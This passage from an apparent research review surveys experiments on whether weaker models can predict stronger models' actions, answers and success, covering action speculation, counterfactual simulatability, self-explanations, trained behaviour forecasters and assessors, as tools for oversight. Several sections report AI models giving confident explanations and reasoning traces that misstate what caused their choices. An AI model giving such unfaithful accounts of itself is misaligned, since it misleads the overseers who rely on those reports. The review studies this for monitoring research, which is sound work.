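Ye and colleagues used GPT-5 as both target and predictor in chess. The target used high reasoning effort, while the predictor used low effort and was prompted to guess quickly. The predictor's three guesses included the target's move 54.7% of the time. If the first guess was the most accurate of the three, that guess alone was right at least 18% of the time. The test covered five runs of 30 steps, so the 54.7% figure has a margin of error of at least eight percentage points.

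The predictor here is weaker than the agent only in that it uses less effort. Ye and colleagues chose this design because the same model with a different prompt gave the most accurate predictions, which fits the view that similarity between predictor and agent matters. The predictor's confidence was also informative. When the system acted only on moves it rated more than 50% likely to be right, it saved more time, at a lower cost, than when it always acted on one or two guesses.

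In the customer-service test, a simulated shopper asked for things like returns and order changes. The predictors were Gemini 2.5 Flash and three sizes of GPT-5, and between 22% and 38% of the tool calls they guessed were correct. Stronger predictors did better, and pooling the guesses of two models did better still. However, each predictor had to guess what the shopper would ask before it could guess the agent's calls, so many of the misses may have come from wrong guesses about the shopper. Ye and colleagues do not name a target model for this test, so it can't show the effect of a capability gap.

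The web-search test used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages. While a search was running, the predictor guessed what Wikipedia would return, and the target, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose its next search based on that guess. With three guesses, this search matched the real one up to 46% of the time. The figure mostly measures how well a model can predict Wikipedia's results, since the target itself chooses the next search.

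### Predicting recorded runs

Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) give clearer evidence on predictors and targets of unequal strength in *Speculate with Memory*. They recorded each target's runs once and then asked several predictors to guess each next action, so every predictor faced the same decisions. A guess counted as correct only if it exactly matched the target's action.

The predictors also had a memory of earlier runs, which grew after each completed task. It could include counts of how often one action followed another, examples of similar past situations, and a record of the predictor's own mistakes. The table gives the accuracy of a single guess without memory and with the memory setting that worked best.

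| Tasks | Target | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using websites (WebArena) | GPT-5-mini | 19.8% → 23.7% | 7.3% → 16.3% | – |
| Using websites with images (VisualWebArena) | GPT-5-mini | 12.5% → 17.4% | 4.2% → 9.1% | – |
| Customer service (τ²-bench) | GPT-5.4 | 12.7% → 19.9% | 23.9% → 30.3% | 20.0% → 24.2% |
| Wikipedia questions (HotpotQA) | GPT-5.4 | 20.5% → 27.5% | 19.1% → 23.4% | 30.7% → 32.8% |

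Memory raised accuracy by 2 to 9 percentage points, but no predictor correctly named as many as a third of the target's actions. On the two website benchmarks, GPT-4.1-mini gained roughly as much from the record of its mistakes as from the examples of similar situations, and adding the counts of common sequences sometimes made its predictions worse. The customer-service result depends somewhat on task order. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy with full memory fell from 19.9% to about 17.5% when the researchers shuffled the tasks or grouped them by type.

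Successful runs were easier to predict than failed ones. Without memory, GPT-4.1-mini named 26.7% of GPT-5.4's actions on the Wikipedia questions that GPT-5.4 answered correctly and 12.7% on those it got wrong. The other three benchmarks showed the same pattern. One might expect the opposite if the stronger model were hard to predict mainly because of its skill. Li and colleagues suggest that failing agents search more erratically. Task difficulty could also explain the pattern, since agents are more likely to succeed at easy tasks, which are also more likely to have an obvious next step. The result is inconvenient for an overseer because the predictions are least accurate in the runs that go wrong.

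### Why the scores differ so much

Two experiments on the same customer-service benchmark gave very different results. GPT-4.1-mini without memory named 12.7% of GPT-5.4's actions. When Bai and colleagues used Qwen3-4B to predict the much larger Qwen3-32B, its predicted arguments exactly matched those in the larger model's tool calls 59.0% of the time. But GPT-4.1-mini had to guess the customer's or tool's reply before it could guess GPT-5.4's next action, while Qwen3-4B saw everything Qwen3-32B had seen. Most of the calls in the Qwen experiment also went to two of the 30 available tools. Because of these differences, the higher score doesn't show that Qwen3-32B is easier to predict.

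The number of guesses also matters. On the Wikipedia questions, running three copies of GPT-4.1-mini as the predictor raised accuracy by only 5.6 points, from 27.5% to about 33%. Three independent guesses, each with a 27.5% chance of being right, would include the right action 62% of the time, but the copies had identical prompts and mostly made the same guess. Asking one model for three different moves, as in the chess test, should cover more possibilities.

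Accuracy depends more on whether the predictor has to name the arguments as well as the tool. Bai and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B to predict its own next tool call before it had done any reasoning. Across five benchmarks, it named the right tool 74.6% to 99.6% of the time, but got all the arguments right only 7.6% to 83.9% of the time. The 99.6% score is uninformative because it comes from HotpotQA, where the agent had only one tool. On GAIA, a set of research questions where the agent had two tools, the model named the right tool 98.3% of the time but got all the arguments right only 7.6% of the time.

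Some of the arguments are arbitrary. On the website benchmarks, an agent clicks a button by giving its number in a list that software generates for each page. The number can change every time the page loads, so a predictor that has not seen the page can only guess it, and may score zero even if it predicts the right button. Li and colleagues identify these numbers as the main source of errors on websites. On WebArena, GPT-4.1-mini without memory got 40% of the first predicted steps right, and its accuracy fell as the agent moved from general navigation to clicking on particular items.

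Wording causes similar problems with searches. Ye and colleagues found that stronger predictors often scored lower on the Wikipedia questions because their queries were more varied and specific. Weaker models wrote simpler queries that were more likely to match the target's. A more capable predictor can therefore score lower even if it understands the target better.

Bai and colleagues found that guesses rejected as wrong on GAIA still typically matched the first 18 tokens of the call that Qwen3-32B actually made, often 35% to 50% of the call. Much of this overlap is probably the tool's name and argument labels, so it does not show that the guesses had nearly the right content.

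The format of the question can matter even more. When Bai and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to predict its next call in its usual tool-call format, it named the right tool only 4.5% of the time. It tended to skip the intermediate steps and name the tool it would need to finish the task, so it could apparently predict its final step but not its next one. Bai and colleagues switched to a different format for their main tests of this model.

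### Whether a missed action makes a difference

When a weaker model predicts a different action from the one the stronger model takes, the predicted action would sometimes have worked just as well. *DualSpec* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing some of research agents' actions on 103 GAIA questions.

The agents mainly write search queries and choose which of the resulting pages to read. The researchers compared two substitutes that use less compute than a large model that reasons before it acts. One was a smaller model from the same family that also reasons, and the other was the large model itself with its reasoning skipped. The large models were MiroThinker-72B, which was built for research tasks, and Qwen3-32B.

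The smaller model with reasoning wrote search queries closer in meaning to the target's, but the large model without reasoning more often chose the same pages as the target. The researchers then let each substitute make one kind of decision throughout the run, while the target made the rest. The table gives the share of questions the agent answered correctly.

| Who made the decision | MiroThinker | Qwen3 |
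|---|---|---|
| Target makes all decisions | 63% | 29% |
| Smaller model with reasoning writes searches | 63% | 29% |
| Large model without reasoning writes searches | 57% | 23% |
| Smaller model with reasoning chooses pages | 56% | 22% |
| Large model without reasoning chooses pages | 64% | 28% |

The smaller model's queries often differed from the target's, but using them did not reduce the number of correct answers. At least for these agents, most of the differences were probably harmless variations in wording or approach. Using the smaller model's page choices led to about seven fewer correct answers out of 103 questions for each target. A difference of that size could be chance in a single test, but it appeared in both model families.

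The argument from chess implies that a weaker model's wrong predictions should do harm. The results for page choice fit this argument, but the results for search queries do not. Zhong and colleagues suggest that writing a query takes deliberate reasoning, which a small model can also do, while picking a page depends more on what a model learned in training. The target models wrote 1.65 to 2.95 times as much reasoning before a search as before choosing a page.

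The finished system uses a looser test than matching: the large model judges whether each proposed action makes progress, and redoes the step only if its confidence is too low. The agents were about as accurate as the original once the large model redid 20% to 30% of the steps, so 70% to 80% of the proposed actions were good enough by this standard. That is far above the exact-match scores in other studies, but many of the proposals came from the large model itself, running without reasoning.

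A predicted action can be better than the one the target takes. Bai and colleagues found 11 points in the customer-service tasks where Qwen3-32B did not call a tool. When they forced it to name a call anyway, it named one it should have made in nine of the 11 cases. Exact match would count each of these nine calls as an error by the predictor.

### Cheaper, stronger and closer predictors

The ranking of the three predictors that Li and colleagues compared varied by task. GPT-5.4-nano, the cheapest, was the best on customer service, where it predicted GPT-5.4 more accurately without memory than GPT-4.1-mini did with memory. On the Wikipedia questions, GPT-5.4-mini was clearly ahead and GPT-5.4-nano was last. On the websites, where the target was GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4-nano did much worse than GPT-4.1-mini.

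The customer-service result fits the similarity view, since GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini belong to the same generation as the target and both beat the older model. But their shared generation does not explain why GPT-5.4-nano, the smaller of the two, did better than GPT-5.4-mini on customer service and worse on Wikipedia. Simpler phrasing may help on some tasks and not on others. A predictor's price is a poor guide to its accuracy at this kind of prediction.

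Within a model family, larger models predict the target's next call better, and the target itself does best. Ji et al. and Bai et al. both compared smaller Qwen models with the target, which had to name its own next call without reasoning first. Every figure in the table is for a single guess whose arguments had to match exactly.

| Target | Tasks | Smaller predictors | Target without reasoning |
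|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Average of five benchmarks | 0.6B: 9.1%; 1.7B: 18.6% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Average of five benchmarks | 0.8B: 13.7%; 2B: 22.3% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Customer service (τ²-bench) | 4B: 59.0% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Wikipedia questions (HotpotQA) | 4B: 16.1% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Research questions (GAIA) | 4B: 5.6% | 10.9% |

On GAIA, Qwen3-4B correctly named only 5.6% of Qwen3-32B's calls, but Qwen3-32B named only 10.9% of its own (last column). Most of the misses therefore can't be due to the smaller model's lack of ability. Across the three sets of tasks, Qwen3-4B named Qwen3-32B's calls correctly 51% to 75% as often as Qwen3-32B did.

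In these tests, the target lacks its own reasoning. Bai and colleagues showed Qwen3-32B increasing amounts of the reasoning it had written on 118 GAIA questions, then asked it for the call. It got the arguments right 7.6% of the time with no reasoning, 61.0% with the first 80% of it, and 97.5% with all of it. The model seems to work out the details of a call while it reasons, so they may not exist yet when the predictor makes its prediction.

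These comparisons cannot separate the effect of a predictor's strength from that of its similarity to the target, because the strongest predictor in each row is the target itself. Testing a stronger model from another family on the same calls would help separate the two.

Training can greatly improve a model's accuracy in predicting its own actions. Ji and colleagues first fine-tuned their two 4-billion-parameter agents on successful runs and on examples of predicting the next call. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. They alternated four rounds of rewarding each agent for solving tasks with eight rounds of rewarding it for predicting its own calls. The examples always came from the agent's latest behaviour, so its predictions could keep up as that behaviour changed.

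Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-4B's average prediction accuracy from 29.1% to 44.1%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 61.2%. Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy rose from 33.2% to 48.9% and then to 66.3%. Neither agent got worse at its tasks. The training also changed the agents, so part of the gain may come from their calls becoming more regular.

The skill transferred only partly to new kinds of task. A version of Qwen3-4B trained only on search questions predicted 45.6% of its own calls on airline customer service, up from 35.6% before training. The version trained on customer-service tasks reached 68.0%. About a third of the gain carried over, which suggests much of what the agents learned was specific to the tools they used. The smaller predictors did not receive this training, so the results do not show how well a weaker model could learn to predict the same agent.

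### Predicting an opponent in a game

In a game, the target also has a reason to be hard to predict. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tested language models in a repeated game of hide-and-seek with two hiding places. The seeker wins a round if both players choose the same place, and otherwise the hider wins. The opponents were small programs, some of which tried to work out how the other player was learning. The researchers had written the programs' rules, so they knew the exact probability of each choice and could compare it with the model's forecast.

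When GPT-5.4 had a description of how its opponent updated its beliefs, it gave a probability within 0.1 percentage points of the true one at 52 of 54 decision points. When it had to infer the opponent's behaviour from past rounds, its forecasts were typically off by about 25 percentage points. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 chose the best reply 66.7% of the time from past rounds alone and 96.3% of the time when the researchers also told it what the opponent believed.

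Smaller models had the same difficulty. Even when given the opponent's type and settings, Qwen2.5-7B was typically off by 28 percentage points, while always answering 50% would have given an error of 24 points. Training it on the opponents' true probabilities cut the error to 10 points, but its predictions became less accurate when Xie and colleagues withheld the opponent's type and settings.

These opponents are generally far less capable than GPT-5.4, so the experiment reverses the usual capability gap. GPT-5.4 could still fail to predict a simple program because it did not know how the program worked. In this game, a correct description of the target's method helped more than extra reasoning about its past behaviour.

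## Whether explanations, reasoning and past behaviour help the predictor

A weaker model may fail to predict a stronger one because it isn't capable enough, or because it doesn't know enough about the target. GPT-5.4's errors in the hide-and-seek game came mostly from lack of knowledge, since it forecast a simple program poorly until it had a description of how the program worked. It is harder to tell why a small model wrongly guesses a large model's next search. One way to find out is to give the same predictor more information about the target and measure how much its accuracy improves. A large improvement means the predictor was capable enough and had only lacked the information.

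### Predicting the answer to a changed question

Most of these experiments measure counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an observer who has seen a model's answer to one question can predict its answer to a changed version. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* uses this procedure:

1. The target reads a short description, for example of a patient, then judges whether the patient has heart disease and explains its answer.
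2. The researchers choose a second patient from the same dataset who differs in at most two features, such as age and type of chest pain.
3. The predictor sees both descriptions and the target's first answer, and predicts the target's answer for the second patient.
4. The predictor tries again, this time with the target's explanation as well.
5. The researchers compare both predictions with the target's actual answer.

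The gain is the difference in accuracy between steps 4 and 3. A predictor that is already accurate has less room to improve, so the researchers also divide the gain by the most it could have been:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

With GPT-5.2 as the target, explanations raised average accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%. This is a normalised gain of 35%, meaning that explanations removed 9.6 of the 27.5 percentage points of error.

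The experiment used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, on subjects including diabetes, income, employee turnover and moral dilemmas. The 18 target models ranged from Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Explanations improved predictions of every target, by 4 to 11 percentage points. The gain was smallest for Qwen3-0.6B and grew with model size within the Qwen family, but showed no clear trend among the commercial models.

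The table gives each predictor's accuracy across the targets. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash made about a sixth as many predictions as the others.

| Predictor | Without explanation | With explanation | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 23% |

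Explanations narrowed the gap between the worst predictor and the best from 14 points to 7. Gemma 3 27B with an explanation did as well as Gemini 3 Flash without one.

Some of this improvement came from reducing a general tendency to predict changes that didn't occur. When the target gave the same answer to both cases, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 39% of the time without the explanation and 20% with it. Gemini 3 Flash's rate fell from 17% to 12%. The weaker predictors seem to treat almost any difference between two patients as a reason for a different answer. That mistake has little to do with the particular target, so better instructions might correct some of it without any explanation.

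Even with explanations, the predictors were wrong about a fifth of the time, and the targets' inconsistent answers explain only part of that. The researchers reran Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 27B many times on the changed questions. The results imply that always predicting the target's most common answer would have been right about 94% of the time for Qwen and 97% for Gemma. With explanations, the actual predictors were right 81% of the time for both.

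Some explanations suggested the wrong prediction. In 7.7% of cases for GPT-5.2, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one of these, a self-driving car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that, with equal numbers on both sides, it would avoid active measures. But when the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. Explanations helped least on these moral dilemmas, where they removed 6% of errors, compared with 43% for diabetes.

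### Whether the explanation has to be the target's own

An explanation could help the predictor by revealing something about the target, or by providing reasoning about the task that would help with any target. To separate these effects, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. They also used only predictors from outside both families.

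The target's own explanations helped the predictor slightly more than another model's did in all five families. The normalised gain was 35.9% with the target's own explanations and 31.7% with another model's for the GPT-5 models, and 35.0% and 33.2% for the Gemma models. Another model's explanation provided about 88% to 95% of the benefit, and switching to the target's own raised raw accuracy by roughly one percentage point or less. This is consistent with models having some privileged access to their own workings, but most of the gain came from seeing how a capable model might reach the target's answer.

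Reasoning traces show a similar pattern. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) used GPT-5 mini to predict three older and smaller models: Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The predictor saw a Wikipedia passage and the target's answer to one question about it, then predicted the target's answer to a second question. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the target's answer exactly. The table shows how much each kind of information added to the predictor's accuracy.

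| Information about the target's first answer | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning that led to the answer | 18 to 24 |
| The sentence in the passage that most influenced the answer | 10 to 17 |
| An explanation written after the answer | 3 to 4 |
| The single word that most influenced the answer | −1 to 1 |

Much of the benefit remained when the reasoning came from a different model than the one being predicted. Llama's reasoning added 24 points when GPT-5 mini predicted Llama, and an average of 18 when GPT-5 mini predicted the other two models. Both questions came from the same passage, so reasoning about the first could also help answer the second. In one example, the target's reasoning included the point that the passage never mentioned an Office of Eastern Medicine. The second question was when that office was founded, so the predictor could tell that the target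 would probably decline to answer.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found the opposite ranking for Qwen 3 models, whose explanations helped predictors more than their reasoning traces did. The traces averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, so the predictors may have struggled to find the relevant part of a trace. A short explanation that names the deciding factors is useful when the second case differs in only one or two of them, but seeing how the target read the passage helps more when the second question is about a different fact in the same passage.

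### Odd behaviour in ordinary conversations

Explanations stop helping on a less tidy task, which uses the prompt edits that Karvonen and colleagues made to study odd responses in real conversations. The predictor read the conversation and judged whether a particular edit would greatly change how often the behaviour occurred. The right answer was yes if the edit had changed that rate by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it had changed it by at most 15. The false claims of a large effect were plausible, because the investigating model had selected each of those edits as promising enough to test.

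The five predictors ranged from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, and the targets were Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. Adding the target's explanation of its own behaviour improved none of the predictors. The researchers then trained the targets on tens of thousands of reports that listed the causes of earlier behaviour and the experiments behind each one. Explanations from the trained targets helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones less accurate than they were with the conversation alone.

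Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to explanations that were confident, specific and often wrong. In a separate test, Qwen3-8B judged whether people in online posts had behaved badly, after the user had given an opinion. The trained model said the user's opinion had caused its verdict in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed the verdict, and in 82% of the cases where it hadn't, so the explanations gave almost no information about whether the opinion had mattered. A weak predictor may still benefit from a detailed list of possible causes, but a strong one can already think of them, and trusting the list can reduce its accuracy more.

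The two studies probably disagree because their tasks differ. In the medical and financial cases, the target weighs a few listed features, and the changed case differs in those same features. An explanation that mentions age is therefore useful when the second patient is older. Karvonen and colleagues looked for surprising behaviour, often mistakes, where the obvious explanation is more likely to fail. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a function because of the function's parameter names, and the model's ordinary account of the function would not have revealed that cause.

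Reasoning traces can also leave out the cause of a model's choice. When Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it always included *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. But the show was also first on the list. When the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 runs.

Karvonen and colleagues also gave Opus 4.8 three tools that translate the target's internal activity into words or labelled features, but none of them improved its predictions. The tools didn't help GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either. They usually identified both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the link between them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the link appeared in one tool's output in only 0.6% of cases.

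Training a model to write reasoning that helps a predictor works well when there is one known thing to report. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded gpt-oss-120b for reasoning that let another model predict its answers to changed questions. Some prompts contained a planted cue, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured one option, and the predictor had to predict whether removing the cue would change the answer. On these prompts, training added 35 points to a score that balances missed cases against false alarms. On related questions with no planted cue, it raised accuracy by only about 2 points.

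The ordinary questions in that experiment also show that a predictor can anticipate answers it doesn't share. Hase and Potts selected two-option questions on which the target and the predictor disagreed, so a predictor that gave its own answer would nearly always have been wrong. Before any training, the actual predictor was typically right about 75% of the time when it could read the target's reasoning. However, the predictor, Qwen3-235B-A22B, was not clearly the weaker model, since it has about twice as many parameters as the target, gpt-oss-120b.

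### More confident readers

An explanation can make an observer more confident without making them much more accurate. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Each person saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a changed version of the question, then predicted GPT-4's answer to the changed version before and after seeing its explanation. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance.

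Participants' comments show how explanations helped or misled them. One participant had to predict whether GPT-4 would say that few American students are guaranteed lunch at school. The explanation mentioned a programme of free and cheap lunches for eligible students, which gave the participant a rule to apply. Another explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

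Explanations helped language models in the same study much more than they helped people, raising a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger one's by about 15. Some of this gain may have come from the models being more willing to answer, because they first had to decide whether they could infer GPT-4's answer at all. Without explanations, the weaker model's accuracy on one type of question was 40.5%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

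The weaker predictors gained more, as they did in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. But a weak predictor is less able to notice when an explanation is wrong, and the people in this study became much more confident in their predictions even though the predictions barely improved. If an overseer relies on a weak predictor because it seems confident, a persuasive explanation could make the oversight worse.

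### Training on the target's past behaviour

Researchers can train a predictor on what the target has done instead of asking the target to explain itself. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 examples of prompt edits and their measured effects on its own behaviour. After this training, its predictions ranked true claims above false ones about as well as the predictions of Opus 4.8, a far stronger model that had no such training. Llama-3.1-8B learned to predict Qwen equally well, so the record of Qwen's behaviour was useful to another model too.

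Levy and colleagues took this further with a model they call a behaviour forecaster. Their main target was OLMo-3-7B-Think, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The forecaster began as a copy of the target, with new output layers that produce a number instead of text. It made two kinds of forecast from one complete run, including the reasoning trace.

The first was how likely the target was to repeat its answer. To get the correct values for training, the researchers ran the target ten times on each prompt. If c of n usable runs gave the same answer as the run in question, the value was

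repeat rate = (c − 1) / (n − 1)

An answer that appeared in 7 of 10 runs has a repeat rate of 6/9, or 0.67. The formula subtracts 1 from both numbers to avoid counting a run as a repeat of itself.

The second forecast was how much the answer depended on each part of the prompt, such as a sentence of evidence. The researchers removed one part at a time and ran the target ten more times. The correct value was the proportional fall in how often the original answer appeared, with any rise counted as zero:

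effect of removal = (original share − share after removal) / original share

If the target gave an answer in 90% of runs with a sentence and 30% without it, the effect was 0.67.

The prompts came from three datasets: factual claims with evidence from Wikipedia, logic puzzles and mathematical word problems. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 read the same runs and forecast the same quantities, but were not trained on the target's behaviour. The figures are rank correlations between the forecasts and the correct values.

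| Predictor | Repeating the answer | Effect of removing part of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Trained forecaster | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think without training | 0.16 | 0.23 |

Here a trained 7-billion-parameter forecaster did better than Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, using less than a ten-thousandth of their estimated computing power. Strength still mattered among the untrained models, since Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did far better than OLMo did when it read its own run. The forecaster's lead was even larger for a second target, Qwen3.5-2B, where it scored 0.74 and 0.65, compared with 0.27 and 0.52 for Opus 4.6.

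The forecaster's advantage varied by task, though. On OLMo's Wikipedia claims, Opus 4.6 predicted repeated answers slightly better than the forecaster (0.61 against 0.58). On the logic puzzles, the forecaster scored 0.63 and Opus only 0.07. Both did poorly on the mathematical problems, where the forecaster scored 0.14.

Levy and colleagues then removed parts of the forecaster to see which ones mattered. These tests used a slightly different data split, so the full forecaster's scores differ a little from those above.

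| Version of the forecaster | Repeating the answer | Effect of removing part of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| No reasoning trace | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Prompt only | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Random starting weights | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Only the new output layers trained | 0.48 | 0.25 |

The reasoning trace was important for predicting whether the target would repeat its answer, but it made almost no difference to predicting the effect of removals. For removals, showing the forecaster the prompt again after the answer helped more. The forecaster reads from left to right, so the second copy let it judge each sentence knowing what came later. Without that copy, the score fell to 0.58.

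The version trained from random starting weights, using only about 19,000 of OLMo's runs, still predicted repeated answers better than GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did. Even the version given only the prompt did slightly better than those two models, which were given the entire run. Much of the forecaster's advantage probably comes from learning which kinds of question make OLMo's answers vary, which can't be learned from a single run.

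This also limits what the experiment shows about similarity. Starting from OLMo's weights worked better than starting from random ones, but any well-trained language model might have given a similar advantage. Levy and colleagues did not compare OLMo's weights with those of an unrelated model of the same size. Qwen and Llama performed equally in the experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, which suggests the difference might be small.

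What the forecaster learned was also fairly specific to its training data. When the researchers trained it on two of the datasets and tested it on the third, its rank correlations for removals were between 0.37 and 0.65. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 had each scored higher on all three datasets. For repeated answers, the forecaster's score on the logic puzzles was close to zero, but up to about 600 further training steps on that dataset raised it to 0.44. Such a forecaster therefore needs training examples of the target doing the same sort of task, while a strong general-purpose model can make predictions without them.

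These experiments show that information about a target can matter more than a large difference in general ability. But they don't test a weak forecaster on a much stronger target, since OLMo's forecaster was the same size as OLMo and Qwen3-8B's predictors were about as capable as Qwen3-8B. A small model trained on a frontier model's behaviour might also learn where that model's answers vary, but it might not follow the frontier model's reasoning well enough to tell why.

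### Learning an agent's habits from earlier games

Training a new forecaster for every target takes thousands of runs. *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) examines how much a predictor can learn about an unfamiliar agent from at most 16 earlier games. In each game, two agents either bargained over how to divide a sum of money or negotiated a price as buyer and seller. They exchanged messages along with their offers, and the predictor had to predict whether the target would accept an offer and, if not, what it would propose next.

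Their method runs a small language model, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, on the game so far and the decision that the target is about to make. It ignores the model's answer and puts the model's hidden states into one row of a table, along with the offers and a numerical summary of the dialogue. A separate model, designed to learn from tables, predicts the decision by comparing this row with those of past decisions. A label marks which past decisions came from the target.

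The past decisions came mostly from 13 source agents, which had the same instructions but ran on different frontier models from six developers. The 91 target agents came from a student competition in December 2025. They all ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash or Flash-Lite, but differed in their prompts, control programs and fixed rules. For comparison, the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the current game and the same earlier games played by the target, and asked it to predict the target's decision directly.

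The table gives the chance that each method rated a randomly chosen acceptance above a randomly chosen refusal, after 16 earlier games.

| Method | Bargaining | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Table of offers and dialogue | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Same table with the small model's hidden states | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Earlier games by the same agent helped most in bargaining, where the best score rose from about 0.67 with no earlier games to 0.83 with 16. Memory of earlier runs had a smaller effect on predictions of agents' next actions, though accepting or refusing an offer is a much simpler choice than writing a search query. Removing the label that identified the target's own decisions lowered the bargaining score to 0.78, so the target's individual habits mattered beyond what agents in general tend to do.

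Direct prompting was especially poor at predicting the size of the next offer. In bargaining, Gemini 2.5 Flash typically did worse than always guessing the average offer, even when given 16 earlier games. For a $10,000 split, the predictor using the table without hidden states had a typical error of $552, and adding hidden states cut this to $473. In negotiation, hidden states made no clear difference to these predictions, because the earlier offers already contained most of the information the predictor needed.

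The table-based system could learn from up to 3,000 decisions by the source agents, while Gemini 2.5 Flash saw only the target's earlier games. The two also used different methods, so the difference in their scores can't be attributed to the size of the language model, and it doesn't show that a weak model predicts agents better than a strong one. In bargaining, a version of the table with only the offers and agent labels, and no language model, scored 0.80, which already beat direct prompting.

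The capability gap between predictor and target is also unclear. Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted agents built on itself or a smaller Gemini model, so there was little or no gap in the underlying model. There was a gap for the small models, but some of the targets' decisions may have come from a fixed rule in a student's program, and a predictor can learn such a rule from a table without matching Gemini's reasoning. A fairer test would give a small and a large model the same past decisions, feed each model's hidden states into the same table, and use targets whose choices depend on their own reasoning.

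## Whether a weaker model can judge what it cannot predict

Suppose a strong model is about to fix a bug in a large program. A weaker model could try to write the same fix in advance, as speculative decoding and action speculation require. It could instead estimate whether the fix will work before seeing it, or wait for the fix and check it. These tasks take different abilities. Someone who can't factor a large number can still confirm the factors by multiplying them. Someone who has watched a programmer fail at similar bugs can forecast another failure without being able to program.

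The chess argument implies that success should be easier to predict than the moves that lead to it. But a judge that shares the target's weaknesses will tend to rate the target's mistakes as correct, because it would have made the same mistakes.

### How an assessor is trained and scored

An assessor makes its forecast before the target attempts the task, whereas a verifier checks the result afterwards. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2025), in *What should an AI assessor optimise for?*, describe how researchers build an assessor:

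1. Run the target on many tasks and record its score on each.
2. Describe each task by a set of numbers, for example ones calculated from its wording. If the assessor will cover several targets, describe each target too, for example by its size.
3. Train a model to predict the recorded scores from these descriptions.
4. Test it on tasks that it did not see in training.

After that, the assessor can forecast the result of a new task without running the target at all.

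Training usually rewards the assessor with a proper scoring rule, which gives the best average score to an honest probability. One such rule is the logarithm of the probability that the assessor gave to what actually happened. If the target succeeds on 70% of tasks of some kind and the assessor forecasts success with probability f, its average score is

0.7 × ln(f) + 0.3 × ln(1 − f)

This is highest when f is 0.7, so exaggerating in either direction costs the assessor points.

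Researchers then test for two qualities. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate successes from failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance of ranking a success above a failure (0.5 for guessing). Calibration is whether the probabilities match what happens. To measure it, researchers group similar forecasts and compare each group's average forecast with its actual success rate:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of all forecasts) × |average forecast − success rate|

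Suppose an assessor forecasts an 80% chance of success on half of the tasks and 60% on the other half, and the target succeeds on 70% of the first half and 60% of the second. The calibration error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. An assessor can do well on calibration and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. For example, if it forecasts the target's overall success rate for every task, its calibration is perfect but its AUROC is 0.5, which is chance level.

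*100 instances is all you need* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo, 2024) reports that Zhou et al. (2022) used a small language model as an assessor to reject almost half of a much larger model's failures before running the larger model. The 2024 paper's own assessors, which covered OpenAI models up to an early 2024 version of GPT-4, worked much less well on kinds of question that were missing from their training data.

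### Forecasts on unfamiliar tasks

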